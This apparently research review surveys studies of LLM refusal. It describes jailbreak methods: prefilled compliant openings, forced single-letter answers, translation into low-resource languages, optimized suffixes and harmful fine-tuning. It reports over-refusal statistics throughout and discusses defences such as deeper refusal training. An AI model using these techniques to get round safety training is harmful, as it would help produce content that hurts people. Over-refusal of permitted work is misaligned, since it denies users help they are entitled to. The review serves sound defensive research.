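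Evidence on the newest commercial models is less direct. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tried persuasive rewording in a single attempt, without feedback from the target. The rewording succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Claude Fable 5, 3.00% on Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on Claude Fable 5.1. Those rates are far below the 57% that one past-tense attempt achieved on GPT-4o, but the attacks and judges were different. *JailMeter* (2026), which scored 11 older attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models, also found that success generally fell in newer models. Past-tense rewording still works on some models, and Mukhopadhyay (2026) built an attack on image generators around it in *PAST2HARM*.

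### Harmless wording that triggers refusal

Training on harmful requests can also teach a model to refuse their harmless parts. For example, a request for help making a fake customer testimonial video includes a polite appeal for help and a plan to make a video, and the training data pairs both with a refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call such harmless cues refusal triggers in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*.

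Researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite harmful training requests so that only the harmless content remained. They then gave safety training to a version of Llama-3 whose refusals had already been removed. Before this training, the model refused 4% of the harmless rewrites. Afterwards, it refused all of them if the training consisted only of refusals, and 71% if harmless examples made up most of the training objective. Refusals became rarer as the rewrites moved further from the original requests. In the second condition, the model refused 71% of close paraphrases, 64% of paraphrases that dropped one detail, and 45% of those allowed to drop several.

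Developers usually balance refusals with general-purpose harmless examples, which may look nothing like the harmful requests. The rewrites led Xue and colleagues to fix this mismatch by replacing about 22,000 such examples with 248 harmless ones that matched the refusal triggers.

| Test on Llama-3 | Before safety training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
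| Refusals of harmless JailbreakBench requests | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Refusals of hard OR-Bench requests (harmless) | 17% | 100% | 59% |
| Refusals of school maths problems | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Non-refusals of harmful HEx-PHI requests | 85% | 0% | 2% |
| Non-refusals of harmful SORRY-Bench requests | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal for a small loss of safety. Xue and colleagues say the matched examples brought over-refusal below its starting level, but in most of their tests it stayed well above that level. With reinforcement learning in place of supervised fine-tuning, refusals of the harmless JailbreakBench requests rose from 10% to 18%, compared with 67% for the general examples. The comparison may be unusually favourable to the matched examples, because training on the general data produced a badly trained model that refused 96% of school maths problems.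 The safety tests in the table used plain harmful requests and were scored by looking for refusal phrases, so they provide little evidence about held-out attacks. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) also reports that training on pairs that keep the topic but change the requested act reduced over-refusal.

A single word can trigger a refusal. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless requests that eight recent open models refused and replaced one word with a synonym that had no harmful associations. The swap lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. Swapping a word that they expected to be irrelevant changed the rate by at most 2 points, so editing alone did not cause the drop.

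They also added an unrelated alarming word to the end of harmful requests that all eight models had sometimes answered. Refusal rose by 10 to 49 points. In Qwen3.5-4B, refusal rose even on prompts where the model could reliably identify the word that did not belong when asked in a separate chat.

By contrast, adding words that name a playful or literary style lowered Qwen3.5-4B's refusal of harmful requests by 19 points, compared with adding neutral words of the same length. Words suggesting education, authorisation or fiction might reassure a person, and Zhang and colleagues had expected them to lower refusal too, but none of these groups had a clear effect.

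### Personas and claimed roles

Assigning a model a persona can make it refuse even harmless tasks. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) told 16 open models to adopt one of 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability. The models then had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, or rate a text's politeness or offensiveness. The prompts came in nine paraphrases. To avoid testing every combination, the researchers sampled personas and paraphrases at random for each text.

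The task made a large difference to refusal rates. Models refused 1.4% of the logic questions, 5.6% of the politeness ratings and 14.7% of the offensiveness ratings. The choice of model mattered even more. On offensiveness, Llama-2 13B refused 87% of the time, while Qwen2.5 32B never refused. Average refusal rates by persona ranged from 4.2% for an able-bodied person to 14.7% for a Black person. Paraphrases that allowed a free answer drew more refusals than those that required a label.

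Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work had overestimated persona effects, partly because it tested few tasks and models. That is fair on average, but the effects were large in particular models. Gemma-2 9B refused to give 13.2% of the offensiveness ratings with a persona and almost none without one. Six of the 16 models refused nothing with or without a persona. The models all date from before 2025, and the effects of personas and paraphrases were already smaller in the more capable ones.

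A claim about the user can backfire in a similar way. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more often when told a request came from a lawyer or a supreme court. To test whether the phrasing caused this, the researchers paraphrased the claim. With the lawyer claim, Llama's refusals barely changed (11 and 12 out of 200), but Apertus's rose from 34 with the original wording to 57 with the paraphrase. Both wordings raised refusals, but for Apertus the size of the effect depended heavily on phrasing.

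### Multiple-choice questions

Refusal can also depend on the kind of answer a prompt demands. *When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 300 harmful questions written in Chinese and English, each with four harmful options and no option to decline. The questions were posed in seven formats, from an open question to a demand to choose an option and justify it. A reply that gave only an option's letter did not count as a successful attack.

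On the Chinese questions, switching from the open format to the justified choice raised attack success from 1% to 31% on GPT-4o and from 0% to 72% on DeepSeek-V3.2. Success changed little on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, reaching 1.7% and 5.7%. It fell again when the prompt also demanded a concrete procedure, from 78% to 6% on Llama-3.1-8B. Models thus refused more often when asked for more harmful detail, perhaps because the prompts then resembled the requests in safety training more closely.

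The attack succeeded much more often against the two strongest models when GPT-5 had written the questions, reaching 83% on GPT-5 itself and nearly 100% on Claude Sonnet 4. Chen and colleagues caution that these questions may have been subtler or less clearly harmful. Adding an option to refuse, or a reminder about safety, brought the success rate close to zero on several of the stronger models. This suggests those models could recognise the harm but treated the listed options as the only permitted answers.

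These prompts changed several things at once, including adding answer options, framing the question as a test and restricting the form of the answer. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, separated the effects of these changes using WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. They estimated refusal from the probability that the answer would begin with "I", as nearly all of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals do. On 154 questions that the model usually refused when they were open-ended, this probability was about 0.5 when the prompt contained only the question and its options. A sentence introducing a multiple-choice question left it between 0.34 and 0.52. An instruction to reply with just a letter cut it to about 0.05.

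The instruction had the same effect in the system prompt and the user's message, and in three wordings. Qwen3-8B behaved similarly. A single-letter answer reveals far less than the justified answers that Chen and colleagues counted, so this result does not explain all of theirs. But one harmless-looking part of the prompt does suppress refusal, by restricting how the answer can begin.

### Other languages

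Andriushchenko and Flammarion contrasted changing a request's tense with changing its language, citing earlier evidence that refusal training in English carries over to other languages. Newer results suggest that this depends on the language. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) built 385 pairs of harmful and harmless requests with similar structure and length. They translated the pairs into 18 languages, grouped by how much training data exists for each, and tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

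Simply translating harmful requests got them past Llama-3.1-8B's refusals about 8% of the time in the best-resourced group of languages, which includes English, Spanish and Chinese. In the two groups with the least data, the rate was over 70%, and in Yoruba it was 100%. Writing a translated request in a different alphabet had its largest effect on some better-resourced languages. Korean requests written in Latin letters got past refusals 99% of the time on Llama and 98% on Aya-Expanse-8B. Translating only the words that made a request harmful, and leaving the rest in English, worked moderately well in all four language groups.

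These rates measure failures to refuse, which are not necessarily harmful answers. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested three older open models with requests in four languages with little training data, three of which also appear in *Minionese*. When they counted every response without a refusal phrase as a success, the attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases. The rate was 2.7% when they used a judge model that also scored how specific and convincing the answer was. In 31 of 50 responses that they read from one model, the model had only translated the request back into English.

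Ifebi and colleagues discarded incoherent responses, but their filter checked only a response's language, length and characters, not whether it answered the question. A response that merely translated the question back into English could pass. Their results are good evidence that refusal weakens in languages with little training data, but they don't reliably measure how much usable harmful help a user would get. The weaker refusal will probably matter more as models become more fluent in those languages.

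### Which features matter across models?

Whether a request is harmful still strongly affects refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) sorted existing prompts by whether they were harmful and whether they contained alarming words. A Qwen model refused every harmful prompt, with or without such words, but also refused 59% of harmless prompts that contained them. A second model refused 66% of harmful prompts with alarming words, 59% of harmful prompts without them, and 12% of harmless prompts with them. The prompts were not matched pairs, so other differences between the groups could have affected these rates. The rates also cover only direct requests, and a model that refuses every direct request may still answer a reworded one.

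Grammatical form has the most consistent effect of the features of wording. The same form weakened refusal the most in all 16 models that Klerings and colleagues tested. Multiple-choice formats weakened refusal in most of the 14 models that Chen and colleagues tested, though the strongest models resisted questions written by people. Languages with little training data weakened refusal in all three models tested. Personas had large effects in a few older models and none in others.

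Individual words affected refusal in every model Zhang and colleagues examined, but the strength of each word's effect varied between models. They ranked words by how strongly each pushed a model towards refusal. The other seven models' rankings correlated with Qwen3.5-4B's at 0.36 to 0.76, so a list of trigger words from one model would be an unreliable guide to another.

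## Why does refusal depend so much on the first words of the answer?

Telling a model to reply with a single letter suppresses refusal. Telling it to begin with words of agreement also did so in the 2023 ablations. Both instructions restrict how the answer can begin. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that this matters so much because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer and leaves the rest close to what pretraining produced. They call this problem shallow safety alignment.

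The experiments mostly used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma 7B, small chat models that are now outdated. Most tests used the 330 harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

### What a refusal opening does to a base model

Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful requests, and Gemma began with "I am unable" on 96.7%. To test whether these phrases were only a habit of style, Qi and colleagues took the base models, which have had pretraining but no safety training, and had them continue from the first words of a refusal.

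| Opening supplied to the base model | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

*Harmful answers in percent.*

Nobody had trained these models to refuse, but pretraining text contains many refusals, and a writer who starts one rarely goes on to comply. Safety training could therefore get almost all of its visible effect by making a few opening words more likely. The experiment shows that this shortcut is possible, but it doesn't show that safety training works this way in practice.

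### Measuring the change token by token

To look for the shortcut in trained models, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model. At every position in an answer, a model gives each possible next token a probability. The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the chat model gives token v the probability p(v) and the base model gives it q(v), after the same request and the same earlier tokens, then

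KL = Σ p(v) × ln( p(v) / q(v) ),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. The result is zero if the two models agree exactly and grows as they diverge.

Suppose a reader asks the library's assistant how a novel ends, and that only three tokens are possible at each position.

| Position in the answer | Next token | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | "Sorry" | 0.10 | 0.98 |
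| | "The" | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| | Anything else | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| After "The murderer is the" | "butler" | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| | "gardener" | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| | Anything else | 0.17 | 0.20 |

At the first token, the divergence is 0.98 × ln(9.8) + 0.01 × ln(0.017) + 0.01 × ln(0.033), or about 2.16. At the later position, it is about 0.006. Training has made the assistant very likely to open with an apology, but once an answer has started, the assistant reveals the murderer almost as readily as the base model would.

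Qi and colleagues calculated this divergence along harmful answers that a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had given to the 330 requests. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

This fits the shortcut, but other causes could produce the same curve. The comparison captures everything that chat training changed, including tone and format. Qi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the difference between chat and base models faded over the length of ordinary answers unrelated to safety. The predictions of any two models may differ less once a long context has narrowed what comes next.

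### Why training leaves the rest of the answer alone

The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Suppose training lowers the first probability from 0.6 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The probability of the harmful answer falls from 54% to 0.09%, even though the model is just as likely to complete the answer once it has produced the first token.

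Ordinary training does little to change what the model writes after the first words. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates written responses, and people do not naturally write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded only for responses it generates itself. Once it opens nearly every response to a harmful request with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful answer that could be penalised. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical account in which the later words of a refusal are already so predictable that training barely adjusts them.

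A different training design can shift the effect of safety training beyond the first words of the answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that learns to assess a request before committing to an answer. The model diverges from the version without safety training throughout the assessment, and most strongly near the decision.

### Four attacks, one explanation

If refusal depends on the first few tokens, anything that gets the model past them without refusing should lead to a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues use this idea to explain four kinds of attack, but the strength of their evidence varies widely between them.

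The most direct evidence comes from prefilled answers, in which the attacker supplies the opening words and the model continues from them. Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the beginnings of the harmful answers they had collected. The share of harmful answers rose from almost zero to 42.1% with 5 supplied tokens, 51.5% with 10 and 57.0% with 40. The requests stayed the same, so the openings must have caused the rise. The share levelled off well below 100%, which suggests that safety training had some effect beyond the opening, though the strict scoring may account for part of the gap.

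Prefilling the start of an answer still works on recent open models, but simple agreement is no longer very effective. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tried 23 kinds of opening, with five variants of each, and counted a kind as successful on a request if any of its variants worked. Across six leading models, a general phrase of agreement succeeded on 19.6% of requests on average, agreement that named the topic on 47.1%, and the best kind of opening on 73.7%. An attacker who could try all 23 kinds succeeded on nearly every request for most models and on 75% for the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones.

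Several of the reasoning models that Struppek and colleagues tested refused in the final answer only after writing out harmful content in their reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did better against openings placed in its reasoning, which succeeded on 25% of requests even with all 23 kinds available. But success rose to at least 99% when the attack skipped the reasoning and supplied the start of the final answer. Companies that run their own models can block this attack by rejecting prefilled answers. Anthropic, which offered prefilling when Qi and colleagues wrote, stopped accepting prefilled answers with its Claude 4.6 models.

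The second attack adds to the request an optimized suffix, a string of tokens found by an automated search. The search usually aims only to make an agreeable opening more probable. This narrow target is enough for the attack to work, which fits the diagnosis well. However, the suffix also changes the text the model reads before it answers, and Qi and colleagues did not test whether it weakens refusal in other ways.

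The third attack relies on models picking each token partly at random, which occasionally produces an improbable opening. An attacker can generate many answers under different randomness settings and keep the most harmful one. This attack succeeded on 54.9% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. Qi and colleagues infer that the harmful answers began with improbable openings. Counting how many did could confirm this.

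The fourth is fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains the model further. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The share of test requests that the model answered harmfully rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps (updates to the model's weights), 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Training errors were largest on the first few tokens of the answers, and the model's predictions for those tokens changed the most.

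Harmless data had a similar but weaker effect. Ten steps of training on conversation summaries raised the rate of harmful answers to 22.1%. Qi and colleagues hypothesize that the chat model tended to open with a cheerful phrase, which the summaries lacked, so training made large corrections to the first tokens and disrupted refusals as a side effect.

### Does fine-tuning change only the opening?

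In *No, of course I can!* (Kazdan, Yu and colleagues, 2025), researchers tested the fine-tuning account by splitting the probability of a harmful answer in two:

P(harmful) = P(refusal opening) × P(harmful, given a refusal opening) + P(other opening) × P(harmful, given another opening).

They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on up to 5,000 examples of various kinds, then forced particular openings to estimate each part.

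| Extra training | Opens with refusal | Harmful after refusal opening | Harmful after other opening | Harmful overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 4 | 87 | 9 |
| Harmless answers that open with agreement | 13 | 3 | 86 | 56 |
| Harmless answers by an obedient persona | 17 | 5 | 87 | 73 |
| Harmless answers that follow a refusal | 86 | 65 | 87 | 56 |
| Harmful answers | 4 | 78 | 97 | 96 |

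*All figures in percent.*

The first row strongly supports Qi and colleagues' findings on a newer model. Before any attack, Llama-3-8B gave a harmful answer 87% of the time when its response began with something other than a refusal, and 4% of the time when it began with a refusal. Training the model on agreement or on an obedient persona changed almost nothing except how often it opened with a refusal.

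Training on harmful answers raised the rate of harmful answers from 4% to 78% even when the answer opened with a refusal, which a change to the first few tokens cannot explain. But Kazdan and colleagues used many more examples than Qi and colleagues, so the first few gradient steps may still act mainly on the opening.

The remaining attack was hard to block because it kept the refusal opening and broke the link between that opening and what follows. When Kazdan and colleagues had the original model write the first 15 tokens of every response, the success rates of the agreement and persona attacks fell to between 10% and 17%, close to the rate before fine-tuning. The attack that keeps the refusal still succeeded 29% to 60% of the time. It also succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-4o, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and 72% on Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon's, though both models are now old.

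### Training the model to turn back

Qi and colleagues tried two repairs, and the first fills the gap in the training data. They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training examples, the model learned to refuse straight away. In the other half, it was given between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and learned to continue with the refusal. Such examples never arise in ordinary training because they switch oddly from an answer to an apology mid-sentence. Training also included harmless requests paired with the model's own earlier answers, which kept its other behaviour stable.

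| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens prefilled | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 40 tokens prefilled | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimized suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Optimized suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Repeated sampling, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Repeated sampling, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3 | 1.0 |

*Attack success rate in percent.*

The divergence from the base model rose sharply on later tokens, so the training did reach deeper into the answer. Prefilled answers almost stopped working as an attack, but the model had been trained on them. Suffix and sampling attacks are better tests because they were not used in training, and the repair reduced their success without solving the problem. Part of that improvement may come from extra practice at refusing, since the comparison model had received no further safety training.

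The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. But these instructions are a weak test of over-refusal, because few of them resemble harmful requests.

The repaired model also stayed safer than the original after later fine-tuning, especially on harmless data. After training on conversation summaries, it gave harmful answers 2.1% of the time, compared with 23.4% for the original. Training on 100 harmful answers still raised that rate to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original.

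### Holding the first tokens in place

The second repair changes how fine-tuning works, so that it cannot move the first few tokens far. Standard training pushes up the probability of every token in the training answer. Qi and colleagues multiply each push by a weight. If the token is now r times as probable as it was in the original model, the weight is

2 / (1 + r^β),

where β sets how strict the limit is. The weight starts at 1, because r is 1 before any training. Suppose a token has become ten times as probable. With β = 2, which they used for the second to fifth tokens, the weight drops to 0.02 and learning nearly stops. With β = 0.1, which they used from the sixth token onwards, it is still 0.89. The first token had an intermediate value of 0.5.

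They also used a warm-up, which keeps the first ten updates small. In an appendix, they report the two changes separately, which is in effect an ablation of the repair.

| Data used to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat | Standard | Warm-up only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| Obedient persona | 79.5 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 8.1 |
| Conversation summaries (harmless) | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
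| Database queries (harmless) | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

*Harmful answers after fine-tuning, in percent.*

The constraint provided most of the protection against training on harmful answers. Against the persona, each change alone achieved much less than both together. With the summaries, the warm-up alone removed nearly all of the harm, while the constraint alone removed almost none. The main results compare standard training without a warm-up to constrained training with one, so they overstate how much the constraint protects against harm from training on harmless data.

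With a weak constraint on every token, the model still gave harmful answers 86.2% of the time after harmful fine-tuning. A strong constraint on every token cut this to 0.5%, but the model learned harmless tasks less well. Its accuracy on school maths problems was 2.1%, compared with 41.7% under standard training, and its score on conversation summaries was 42.5% instead of 51.7%. Constraining mainly the first five tokens avoided most of that loss. Maths accuracy was 37.4%, and scores on summaries and a third harmless task each fell by less than two points.

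That is good evidence that the opening matters in these attacks, but the constraint is not a dependable defence. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune the model without it, so it can only protect fine-tuning services that a developer controls. *Attack via Overfitting* (2025) reports that even with the constraint active, a fine-tuning attack using harmless data reached 92.11% on Llama-2-7B.

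### Continuing the text or refusing

A prefilled answer cannot change how a language model represents the request, because the request comes first and the model computes each token's activations only from that token and earlier ones. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* examined how the prefilled words affect the tokens generated after them in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model. Blocking the first few generated tokens from attending to the prefilled words cut the share of answers with harmful content from 51% to 18%. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other words left the share at 50%.

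The same intervention on the base model cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, even though that model had no safety training to restore. The opening therefore seems to matter mostly because language models tend to continue a text consistently. Tokens after the first also matter. Adding the difference between the model's refusing and complying activations to the first half of a short answer restored refusal on 74% of new requests, compared with only 13% when it was added at the first token alone.

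In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for individual components behind this tendency. They studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They compared prompts that placed the same compliant opening either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the answer. Attacks succeeded much more often when the opening was at the start of the answer, on both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

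Deng and colleagues patched attention heads one at a time to find the ten that most affected the output, then set each to zero during the attack. They called a head a safety head if zeroing it raised the attack's success rate, and a continuation head if zeroing it lowered the rate. On one benchmark, the attack succeeded on 58% of requests to Llama. Zeroing three safety heads raised this to 75%, zeroing three continuation heads lowered it to 44%, and zeroing random heads left it at 58%.

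Those results partly follow from how the two groups of heads were defined. Strengthening the heads instead of removing them was a more independent test, and it had the opposite effects. The attack's success rate fell to 16% with three safety heads at five times their normal strength, and rose to 92% with three continuation heads strengthened. The tendencies to refuse and to continue compete, but the attack still worked on 44% of requests without the three continuation heads, so much of the tendency to continue must come from other parts of the model.

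Safety heads may also do different jobs in different models. When Deng and colleagues asked models only whether a request was harmful, zeroing the safety heads reduced correct answers on harmful requests from 89.0% to 51.5% in Llama but had no effect in Qwen, where the heads seem to act on refusal itself. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) found that disabling up to 20 supposed safety heads reversed at most one refusal per model on plain harmful requests. Other components may take over when those heads are disabled, or the heads may matter mainly when the first words of the answer already favour compliance. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found a small share of heads that work against refusal in reasoning models too.

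Deng and colleagues used the competition between safety heads and continuation heads to design a repair. At each token, they computed the model's predictions once with its safety heads strengthened and once with its continuation heads strengthened, then shifted the normal prediction towards the first and away from the second. They trained a copy of the model to imitate the shifted predictions, which avoids the extra computation. On JailbreakBench requests, attack success fell from 26% to 9% on Llama and from 36% to 8% on Qwen, with little change in general knowledge or instruction-following. Ordinary safety fine-tuning reduced attack success on Llama to 8%, but also lowered its instruction-following score from 31.6% to 26.3%. The test used new requests but the same attack the repair was built on. The judge was given only the first 32 tokens of each answer, so an answer that turned harmful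 later would still have passed.

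## Does training models to refuse later in an answer stop other attacks?

Qi and colleagues' first fix trained a model to break off a harmful answer and refuse. It nearly stopped attacks that prefill the model's answer, and it weakened two other kinds of attack. Lyu and colleagues examined whether such training teaches a model to abandon harmful text wherever it occurs or only to recover from a bad start.

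### Why later tokens change so little

Lyu and colleagues attribute shallow safety training to autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a language model to continue a text in the way it began. A base model can already finish a refusal when given the first few words. Training changes a model most where its predictions are wrong, so the rest of the refusal changes it little.

Suppose the library fine-tunes a base model on the refusal "Sorry, I can't reveal the ending." Training raises each token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If "Sorry" has a probability of 0.10, the increase is proportional to 0.90. If "ending" has a probability of 0.95 given the words before it, the increase is proportional to 0.05, which is 18 times smaller.

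The mathematical version rests on a strong assumption. In every refusal and every harmful answer in the training data, there must be a point after which the base model gives each next token a probability above 1 − ε, however small ε is. Lyu and colleagues then prove that the later predictions respond to a change in the model's weights by less than

C × √(2ε),

where C limits how strongly the weights affect the token scores. As ε shrinks, training loses its grip on the later tokens. The proof covers supervised fine-tuning and preference training, but only a limited amount of either, because it requires smaller steps when there are more of them.

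To see how well real models fit the assumption, Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability that two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, assigned to each next token. For both models, the average probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off at around 0.5. They consider this high for ordinary language, in which many different words could come next without changing the meaning, and treat it as support for a softer version of the assumption.

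The proof doesn't apply to that softer version. The factor √(2ε) limits how far the probabilities can move when the scores change, but at ε = 0.5 it equals 1, which every set of probabilities already satisfies. Training would also still push on a token with a probability of 0.5 about half as hard as on a nearly impossible one, and a long refusal contains many such tokens. The measurements support the direction of the effect, but the theory doesn't establish its size.

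*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers a different reason. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights that affect them receive training signals from many positions, while a later token contributes mainly through its own prediction. This would concentrate training on the opening even if the later tokens were hard to predict. Qi and colleagues' repair fits the consistency account better, because its unexpected mid-answer refusals greatly changed the model's later predictions. Both effects could still contribute.

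### Harmful text in the middle of a refusal

If models tend to continue whatever they have begun, harmful text anywhere in an answer should lead to more of it. Lyu and colleagues tested this by cutting off a refusal at a random point, adding the first words of a harmful answer, and letting the model continue. This attack requires the same access as prefilling an answer. It succeeded more than 75% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B.

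They then compared three kinds of extra safety training, each mixed with harmless requests:

- **Plain refusals:** the model learned to refuse the request straight away.
- **Harmful openings:** the model received the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer and learned to continue with a refusal. This is a fixed-length version of Qi and colleagues' repair.
- **Mid-answer spans:** the training program tried 50 harmful tokens at 32 random points in a refusal. It picked the point where the model most favoured continuing the harm over refusing again, and trained the model to refuse from there.

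| Model | Extra training | Attack with mid-answer span | Attack with harmful opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Plain refusals | 76.6–85.8 | 75.3–84.3 |
| | Harmful openings | 18.4–34.3 | 3.8–20.9 |
| | Mid-answer spans | 2.7–5.9 | 6.5–21.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful openings | 18.3–35.3 | 1.3–29.0 |
| | Mid-answer spans | 1.9–10.4 | 1.6–23.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Harmful openings | 13.2–24.8 | 7.1–22.6 |
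| | Mid-answer spans | 0.3–6.6 | 13.8–29.2 |

*Attack success rate in percent. Each range runs from 25 harmful tokens to 100.*

A model can still be attacked after it has written the start of a refusal, so the weakness extends beyond the first few tokens of the answer, where the original diagnosis placed it. Training on harmful openings only partly fixes this. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, that training cut the success rate of 25-token openings to 3.8%, but harmful spans of the same length in the middle of an answer still worked 18.4% of the time.

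Compared with training on plain refusals, training on openings cut the success of mid-answer spans by 60% to 76%. Lyu and colleagues describe this transfer as poor, which is a little harsh. The model did learn something general about abandoning harmful text, although it learned much more about doing so at the position it was trained on.

Transfer in the other direction looks better on the two Llama models, where training on mid-answer spans protected against harmful openings about as well as training on openings did. But a random point in a refusal can fall at or near its start, which weakens this as evidence of generalization. On Gemma-2-9B, training on mid-answer spans protected against openings less well than training on them did, at every length. Lyu and colleagues also did not test random points without the search for the worst one, so the benefit could come from varied positions, harder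 examples or both.

All the rates depend on a crude judge. An attack counted as successful if none of a short list of refusal phrases appeared in the next 50 tokens, so harmless rambling would count as a success. That may be one reason the model trained on plain refusals did so badly against openings. Qi and colleagues, who used a much stricter judge, measured a lower rate for 40-token openings on the original Llama-2-7B-Chat.

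Every repaired model also became easier to attack as the harmful opening grew longer. With 100-token openings, twice the length used in training, attacks succeeded 21% to 29% of the time across all three models and both repairs.

A model can also abandon a refusal without any inserted text. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian et al. (2026) fine-tuned a model on harmful data. Its responses became harmful on 52 of 68 requests for which its initial probability of refusing was between 0.6 and 0.9. Kazdan and colleagues had produced the same pattern deliberately by training models to refuse first and then answer.

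### Attacks that change only the prompt

Most attackers cannot write into a model's answer, so a more useful test is whether the training also stops attacks on the prompt. Lyu and colleagues ran four such attacks on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. None of the four was used in the training.

| Attack | Original Llama-2-7B-Chat | After training on mid-answer spans |
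|---|---|---|
| GCG, an optimized suffix | 34.5 | 2.5 |
| PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| TAP, a branching search through rewritten requests | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| AutoDAN, a search for readable attack prompts | 0.5 | 0.0 |

*Attack success rate in percent.*

The drop for suffixes is large, from 69 successful requests to 5. The other three attacks rarely worked on the original model, so training could not reduce their success much. More importantly, the comparison is with a model that had received no extra training. Lyu and colleagues did not run these attacks on the models trained on plain refusals or harmful openings. Either might have resisted them just as well, simply because it had extra training in refusing.

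They also did not measure over-refusal or general ability. Half of each training batch consisted of harmless requests with the original model's answers, which should have limited over-refusal and loss of ability, but the results cannot show whether the repair stops other attacks while avoiding both problems.

### Checking again during the answer

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) ran the same four attacks on models trained with Qi and colleagues' method. It compared that training with a defence that does not change the model's weights.

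The defence uses the chat template tokens that open the assistant's turn. In ordinary training, these tokens come just before a model refuses, and Zhang and colleagues found that they can also trigger a refusal in the middle of an answer. At regular intervals, the defence copies the unfinished conversation and adds the tokens to the copy. In the first version, the model then writes up to 20 tokens, and the system stops the answer if they contain a refusal. In the second, a probe (a simple classifier trained to tell harmful answers from harmless ones) reads the model's activations at one of the added tokens.

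| Defence on Gemma-2-9B | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 92 | 70 | 88 |
| Training on harmful openings | 18 | 94 | 60 | 78 |
| Added tokens, short continuation | 12 | 6 | 26 | 34 |
| Added tokens, probe | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Separate guard model (Granite Guardian) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

*Attack success rate in percent on 50 requests.*

The second row is the most direct evidence on whether training models to refuse later in an answer stops other attacks. On Gemma-2-9B, training on harmful openings made suffix attacks much less successful but barely affected attacks that rewrite the request. Suffix attacks are usually designed to produce an agreeable opening, and the training teaches a model to recover from one. A rewritten request changes what the model reads before it answers, which the training does not directly address. The training worked better on Llama-2-7B-Chat,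 where average success across the four attacks fell from 47% to 12%.

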